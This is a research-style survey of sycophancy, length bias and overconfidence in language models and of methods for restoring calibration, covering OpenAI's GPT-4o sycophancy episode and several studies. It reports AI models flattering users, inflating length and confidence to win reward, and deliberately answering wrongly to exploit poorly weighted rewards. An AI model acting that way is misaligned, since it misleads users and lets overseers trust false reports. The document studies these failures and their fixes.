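OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

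Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Users' approval was both a reward in training and evidence that training had worked, so the user trial was poorly suited to exposing a bias in that approval.

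OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The explanation fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers. Such raters may share the mistake in the prompt and prefer answers that confirm it. The strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena data is also consistent with the conjecture, though nobody has tested it directly.

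### Agreement before preference training

OpenAI's account shows that user ratings can plausibly make an assistant more sycophantic, but not at which stage of training sycophancy starts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The preference stage used DPO or a related method. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures habits in giving advice, such as validating users' feelings and accepting their framing. All figures are percentages.

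| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
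| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Base models already sided with users' opinions about 72% of the time and readily abandoned correct answers, though some of these changes may reflect general instability rather than deference. SFT added most of the agreeable habits in giving advice. The largest increase late in training, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez test, came from RLVR, which uses no human preferences.

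Yang and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal values that accompanies agreement, and measured how strongly the training texts activated it. SFT and preference examples activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. Preferred answers activated the pattern more than rejected ones in all three model families, so the preference data still pushed towards agreement.

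This is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't begin with preference training in these models, but weaker evidence about human feedback in general. Other models that had already been through preference training generated much of the SFT data, so human preferences may have entered indirectly. The three models are also small and, unlike GPT-4o, were not trained on live user ratings.

### Training for sycophancy and measuring calibration

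A model that learns to endorse false claims might also become more confident in wrong answers. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by comparing three copies of Qwen3-8B. The first had no further training, the second had ordinary SFT on correct answers to trivia questions, and the third had reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. Sahoo then measured each copy's calibration from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions.

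| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| SFT on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Reinforcement learning for sycophancy | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

The sycophantic model had the highest ECE, but this did not differ significantly from the untrained copy's (p = 0.38) or the SFT model's (p = 0.41). The paper therefore doesn't show that calibration collapsed, despite its title.

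The experiment was also a weak test of the idea. Training was short, and Qwen3-8B often corrected the planted errors even before training, so it is unclear how sycophantic the model became. The reward gave up to 0.5 points for confident wording, so even a clear rise in ECE could have come from that bonus. The MMLU questions did not include a user's opinion, although sycophancy should distort confidence most when a user has stated one.

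### Longer answers

Preference training often lengthens answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement in reward comes from length alone. They trained models based on LLaMA 7B with PPO on three datasets and grouped the answers by length, with each group covering a range of 20 tokens. They compared rewards before and after PPO within each group, because rewards should rise among answers of similar length if PPO improved them in other ways.

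The team also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. They used model-based judges to compare the resulting answers with the SFT model's.

| Dataset and source of preferences | Tokens, before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary PPO | Win rate, length-only PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
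| Stack, votes on a question site | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, generated by a model | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. PPO with a reward based only on length did about as well as PPO with the learned reward on all three datasets. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only PPO. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to add description to reach the target length.

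Human raters caused only part of this bias. On WebGPT, they preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Length had become the main factor in the scores, probably because it is easier to learn than quality. Balancing the WebGPT data by length removed the correlation but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Balancing worked much better on Stack, where the resulting answers were shorter than the SFT model's and still beat ordinary PPO's in 57% of comparisons.

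Longer answers also appear at a different point in training than sycophancy. The SFT models in these experiments wrote short answers, which grew longer with PPO. Human feedback isn't necessary for this increase, since Rufus-Air's answers grew longer during stages in which programs supplied the reward.

### What length controls achieve

Developers can now prevent most of the growth in answer length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO against a reward model doubled Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales rewards to discourage needless length kept them at 1,178 tokens, while the Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Evaluators also correct for length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a finding that doing so raised the agreement between AlpacaEval, an automatic test, and Chatbot Arena's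 rankings from 0.94 to 0.98.

Removing length bias from the reward model itself is harder. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward in a standard reward model. The best method in its comparison lowered this only to 0.468.

Other developers have overcorrected for length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score a wrong answer to a school maths problem against a correct one, which was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model gave the padded answers higher scores. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove length bias, gave them lower scores and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The team also found that reward models gave lower scores to hedged answers, and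 that scores depended on the order of the options and on how closely an answer matched the style of particular language models.

Controlling answer length can also damage calibration. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. The penalty shortened answers, but the model's stated confidence rose and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, stated confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

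Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one feature that a reward model favours redirects training towards others, such as confident wording. Part of the explanation may be simpler, since dropping caveats is an easy way to shorten an answer. The length penalties were severe, at 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, and milder ones might do less harm.

Ordinary checks would miss this problem because a reward model can look unbiased on a fixed set of answers and still push a policy towards overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference training and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

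## Methods for restoring calibration

Developers can try to repair a model's confidence by adjusting the finished model's probabilities, fine-tuning it further, changing its preference training, or changing the reward in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Some of these methods correct answer probabilities, and others stated confidence.

### Rescaling a finished model's probabilities

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence without changing its weights. Guo and colleagues found it the simplest and fastest of the methods they compared, and often the most effective. A developer collects questions with known answers, computes the model's logits for them, and finds the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss. From then on, the program divides the logits by T before it reports a confidence.

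Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives 0.78, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.04. If the model is right on 78% of such questions, its confidence now matches its accuracy. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the model still picks the same option and its accuracy doesn't change. This adjustment largely restored the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF policy in 2022.

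Temperature scaling can, however, change the order of confidence across questions. For example, a model might split its probability 0.60 to 0.40 between two options on one question, and on another give one option 0.62 and divide the rest equally among three others. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.42, so the model is now more confident on the first question.

One temperature may not suit every subject. If the answers a model gives with 0.97 confidence are right 78% of the time in law and 97% in geography, a temperature of 2 corrects the model's confidence in law but makes it underconfident by 19 points in geography. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, using the same four open models as Xiao and colleagues. They fitted a temperature either on multiple-choice questions like those in the test or on Alpaca,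 a set of general instructions and answers. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | No change | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for two of the four models. This was a hard test because Alpaca differs from the exam questions in both format and subject. When Xiao and colleagues applied a temperature fitted on one group of exams to another, ECE fell for all four models, though only slightly for OLMo 2. Temperature scaling is therefore better suited to programs that use a model for one kind of question than to general chatbots.

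Other methods that don't change the model's weights have removed few confident errors. Huang and colleagues tested five such methods on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which made 324 of these errors on 4,422 questions. Telling the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of the errors but lost over a third of the correct answers. Asking it to check its own answer removed 4.9% of the errors and lost 19% of the correct answers. The other three methods, which included sampling ten answers and rejecting high-entropy ones, removed 5–8% of the errors and kept at least 97% of the correct answers. Resampling helped little because tuned models usually repeated the same false answer.

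### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Xiao and colleagues instead restored calibration by changing the model's weights. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, starts from the finished model because outsiders often can't get the earlier versions. They trained each model for five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the ordinary log loss on the letter of the correct answer. This loss is large when a model gives a wrong letter a probability of 0.97, so training mainly lowers the model's confidence in its errors.

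A stronger version of the method also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raised accuracy much further but harmed calibration, so a term that penalises calibration error was added. The program groups the training questions by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each group, and trains the model's confidence towards that accuracy. If the model was right on 80% of the questions in its most confident group, the target probability for its top option on those questions becomes 0.8. The program repeats this after each pass.

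| Model | ECE before | ECE, basic version | ECE, stronger version | Accuracy before | Accuracy, basic version | Accuracy, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

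The basic version lowered ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. On ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, its ECE was also 2–7%. That was much better than temperature scaling for OLMo 2 and Mistral, but no better for the other two models. The stronger version's large gain in accuracy did not carry over to ARC-Challenge, where it did about as well as the basic version. Neither version seems to have harmed general answers much. GPT-4 picked the basic version's answers over the original model's in 46% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

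To explain why the stronger version needed an extra term, the team divides models into two regimes, separated by a*, the highest accuracy that a model with zero calibration error can reach. Below a* is the "calibratable" regime, where training can remove the error without reducing accuracy. Above it is the "non-calibratable" regime, where some error must remain. If a* is 60%, for example, a model with 50% accuracy could be perfectly calibrated, but one with 70% accuracy could not.

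This boundary describes what training can achieve in practice, not a mathematical limit. A model that is right 83% of the time could have an ECE of zero by reporting 0.83 confidence for every answer. The team leaves open how to find a* for a given architecture. When they trained a model on the calibration term alone, it drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning was much less successful in the comparison by Jin and colleagues, although four of the five authors had also worked on the original paper. On the same four models, it left an ECE of about 0.24 even when the training and test questions were of the same kind. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 points in the original experiments, so the training may have gone past the point at which it improves calibration. If so, the method is sensitive to its settings.

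Jin and colleagues propose a method called CALM, which aims to build a more general correction into the weights. It gives every token v in the vocabulary its own temperature τ_v and offset l_v during training:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau_v + l_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau_u + l_u)}.$$

This is a bilevel method, with one optimisation problem nested inside another. The outer problem is to choose temperatures and offsets that spread the model's predictions on held-out prompts as widely as possible, which doesn't require the correct answers to those prompts. The inner problem is to find weights that still fit the training answers under those adjustments. Solving this exactly would take too much computation for a large model, so the team uses an approximation that needs only ordinary gradients.

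After training on Alpaca, the models had ECEs of 0.105, 0.038, 0.088 and 0.082 on the exam questions (in the order of the tables), each lower than the unchanged model's. Accuracy fell most for Mistral, from 60% to 52%. Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than CALM on all four models when questions like those in the test were available. Spreading predictions more widely corrects overconfidence only up to a point, and nothing in the outer problem indicates where that point is. The team chose each method's settings by the lowest ECE, which still required some questions with known answers.

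### Teaching the reward model about confidence

Leng and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence during preference training, where they had found that reward models favour answers with high confidence scores. Their first method, PPO-M, changes the reward model in three steps:

1. Take existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers that differ clearly in quality. Add an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and make two copies of each answer, one with a random high score and one with a random low score.
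2. Fine-tune the reward model to favour the high score on the preferred answer y_w and the low score on the rejected answer y_l. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_w,\text{high}) - r(y_w,\text{low})\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(r(y_l,\text{low}) - r(y_l,\text{high})\bigr).$$

3. Run PPO with the new reward model, asking for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

The reward model for Llama 3 8B favoured the high score on 94% of the rejected answers before this training and on 38% afterwards.

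The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. The program removes the confidence score from the answer, has the reward model score the rest, and compares the result r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. With s as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy receives

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if its confidence is 0.9 and 1.6 if its confidence is 0.3. For an answer that scores 0, the rewards at those confidence levels are −0.8 and 0.4. High confidence therefore raises the reward for above-average answers and lowers it for below-average ones.

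Neither method gives the highest reward for stating 70% confidence when the answer has a 70% chance of being correct. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the policy maximizes it by stating full confidence when the expected score is above average and zero confidence when it is below. At zero confidence, the reward is exactly the average score r̄ whatever the answer, so a better answer does not increase it.

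The team tested the methods on six datasets, including school maths, science questions and TruthfulQA. The table shows average results for models that reasoned in writing. The last three rows come from an extension to direct preference optimisation (DPO). For these, the team trained a DPO model further on new pairs of answers, with and without the confidence terms from step 2.

| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
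|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary PPO | 64% | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO-M | 66% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO-C | 66% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary PPO | 63% | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B, PPO-M | 63% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B, PPO-C | 64% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B, original DPO model | 64% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO on the new pairs | 66% | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO with confidence terms | 65% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

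Both PPO methods lowered ECE without reducing accuracy, but the models remained very overconfident. For Llama, AUROC hardly changed, so the model's stated confidence fell but was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The DPO extension improved both measures, though more than half of its reduction in ECE came from the new pairs alone. General answers stayed about as good, with the Llama model scoring 14.6 on Arena-Hard with ordinary PPO, 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C.

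An advantage of this approach is that it needs only preference data. The other training methods here that lower ECE this much require questions with known answers.

### Capping the margin in DPO

To stop DPO from widening the margin m between preferred and rejected answers indefinitely, Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on it in the loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(\min(m,\, M)\bigr), \qquad M = 3.8\,\exp\left(-\frac{H}{\log|V|}\right).$$

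H is the starting model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, and |V| is its vocabulary size. Once a pair's margin reaches M, the loss is constant and the pair no longer affects the weights. The ceiling M is 3.8 where the starting model was certain and 1.4 where it was as uncertain as possible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an entropy of 2, M is 3.1.

The ceiling is still high, since at β = 0.1 a margin of 1.4 already raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one by a factor of about a million. The ceiling therefore prevents runaway growth but does not make the model's probabilities match people's preferences.

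The team trained Mistral-7B for ten passes with and without the ceiling, and counted wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.95.

| Passes | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | ECE, DPO | ECE, with ceiling | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.324 | 0.291 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
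| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The 35% reduction was measured after the eighth pass, but developers often make only one. After one pass, the reduction was 2% for this model and at most 11% for the other three starting models. Even with the ceiling, ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 while accuracy stayed the same, so average confidence must have kept growing below the 0.95 threshold. The ceiling slows the damage from long preference training but doesn't restore calibration. It did protect other abilities, since MMLU accuracy stayed at 62.7% with the ceiling and fell to 61.8% without it.

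### Rewarding honest confidence

When a program can check the answer, the reward can also score the model's stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

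$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

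The Brier penalty alone would not have this effect. If the model's stated confidence equals the probability p that its answer is right, the expected value of the penalty is −p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model could therefore avoid every penalty by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. The table compares expected rewards for a question on which the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right.

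| Reward | Best answer, q = 0.5 | Best answer, q = 0.7 | Best answer, q = 1 | Deliberate error, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |

With the Brier penalty alone, the deliberate error earns most.

The weight of the penalty also matters. If the penalty is multiplied by k, the expected reward for an honest answer is (1 − k)p + kp². At k = 2 this is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by answering hard questions wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether real models learn to do this. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on some of their datasets. The questions in HotpotQA-Modified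 are about supplied passages, and the team removed some of those passages.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness minus the penalty | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% |

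The Brier penalty alone destroyed accuracy on every dataset, and so did the logarithmic score. With the penalty doubled, the model lost a sixth of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and more than half on the hard ones, as the formula predicts. On DeepMath it stopped giving right answers, but on BigMath it did not exploit the reward. Late in training with exploitable rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Some users might prefer that to a guess, and the team does not say when a model should abstain.

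Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards are safe. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Deliberate errors never pay, and honesty is always a best policy, exactly when

$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q} \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(0) \ge g(0).$$

The left-hand condition makes honest confidence optimal. The right-hand condition requires that, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. With a single Brier penalty, both earn 0. The loophole appears with a double penalty, because the right answer then earns −1 and the wrong one 0.

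The same analysis connects these rewards to the benchmark penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, under which a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a given threshold. Damani and colleagues' reward is a weighted average of the scores on such tests over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Stating 70% confidence is equivalent to answering on every test with a threshold below 70% and abstaining on the rest.

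### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from their modified version of HotpotQA and tested it on HotpotQA and six datasets from other subjects. They also trained a separate classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
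|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained for correctness alone must have stated nearly 100% confidence every time, because its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA equals its error rate. The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and improved both discrimination and average confidence. On other subjects it roughly halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still high. The model trained with the penalty also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

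The main drawback is longer output. Answers to HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens with the analysis of uncertainty and 92 with ordinary training. Leaving out the analysis at test time reduced the length to 113 tokens and raised the ECE to 0.09, so most of the benefit comes from the reward. In a second experiment, on maths problems, accuracy on other subjects was slightly lower than with ordinary training (50.9% against 52.5%).

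*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, and uses a separate objective for each. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible policy, not how training reaches it. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward but also uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

Yaldiz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the calibration of answer probabilities. Their method trains the reasoning with GRPO as usual but applies a different loss to the final token, the answer letter. The target is a probability of 1 for that letter if it is right, and equal probabilities for all options if it is wrong. For Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.148 to 0.106 and accuracy fell from 84% to 82%. ECE also fell on the two datasets held out of training.

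These targets still leave some overconfidence. If a model is right with probability p and there are K options, its average target for the chosen letter is p + (1 − p)/K. With four options and a 60% chance of being right, a fully trained model would report 70%.

### Choosing between the methods

The experiments used different models, questions and measures of confidence, so the methods can't be ranked by their ECE figures. The table compares the methods by what they repair, how well the repair carried over to other settings, and how it affected the answers.

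| Method | Signal | Questions unlike the training data | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Answer probability | Worse in two of four models after a large shift | Same top choice |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Answer probability | Good in one study, poor in another | Slightly more accurate on similar exams |
| CALM | Answer probability | Better in all four models | One model lost 8 points of accuracy |
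| PPO-M and PPO-C | Stated confidence | Modest improvement on most tests | About the same |
| DPO with a ceiling | Answer probability | Overconfidence grew more slowly | Better than long training with DPO |
| Extra loss on the final token | Answer probability | Better on both datasets | Within 3 points of GRPO |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | Stated confidence | Error roughly halved but still large | About as accurate on the trained task |

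Temperature scaling is a sensible first choice for a program that sorts documents or answers one kind of exam question. It takes little compute, is easy to undo, and can be tested with a few hundred checked answers. It doesn't help a person reading a chatbot's reply, because it leaves the words unchanged. For stated confidence, the scoring-rule reward has the best evidence, since it improved both ECE and AUROC on unfamiliar subjects, but it requires answers that a program can mark right or wrong. PPO-M and PPO-C can use preferences about open-ended answers, but their calibration was tested only on questions with known answers. Users who can't train the model can still present an answer as their own before asking how likely it is to be right, or ask for several alternatives.

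### Use in released models

There is little public evidence that developers of the leading chatbots use these methods. The closest case among the open training recipes is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was rewarded during training for declining to answer when unsure. A model can learn when to abstain from that reward, but the reward doesn't depend on whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Builders of forecasting bots correct probabilities after the model produces them, by capping them or fitting them to past outcomes.

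More direct evidence comes from models that choose between fixed options rather than hold conversations. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reports that TypeSafe trained its model Jev with what it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but has not published the details. An open reimplementation samples an option from the model's probabilities. The reward is 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. An option with a probability of 0.9 therefore gets a reward of 0.1 when right and -0.9 when wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, these rewards average to zero and training leaves the probability unchanged. Laya, an open model for similar tasks, also learns from a proper scoring rule.
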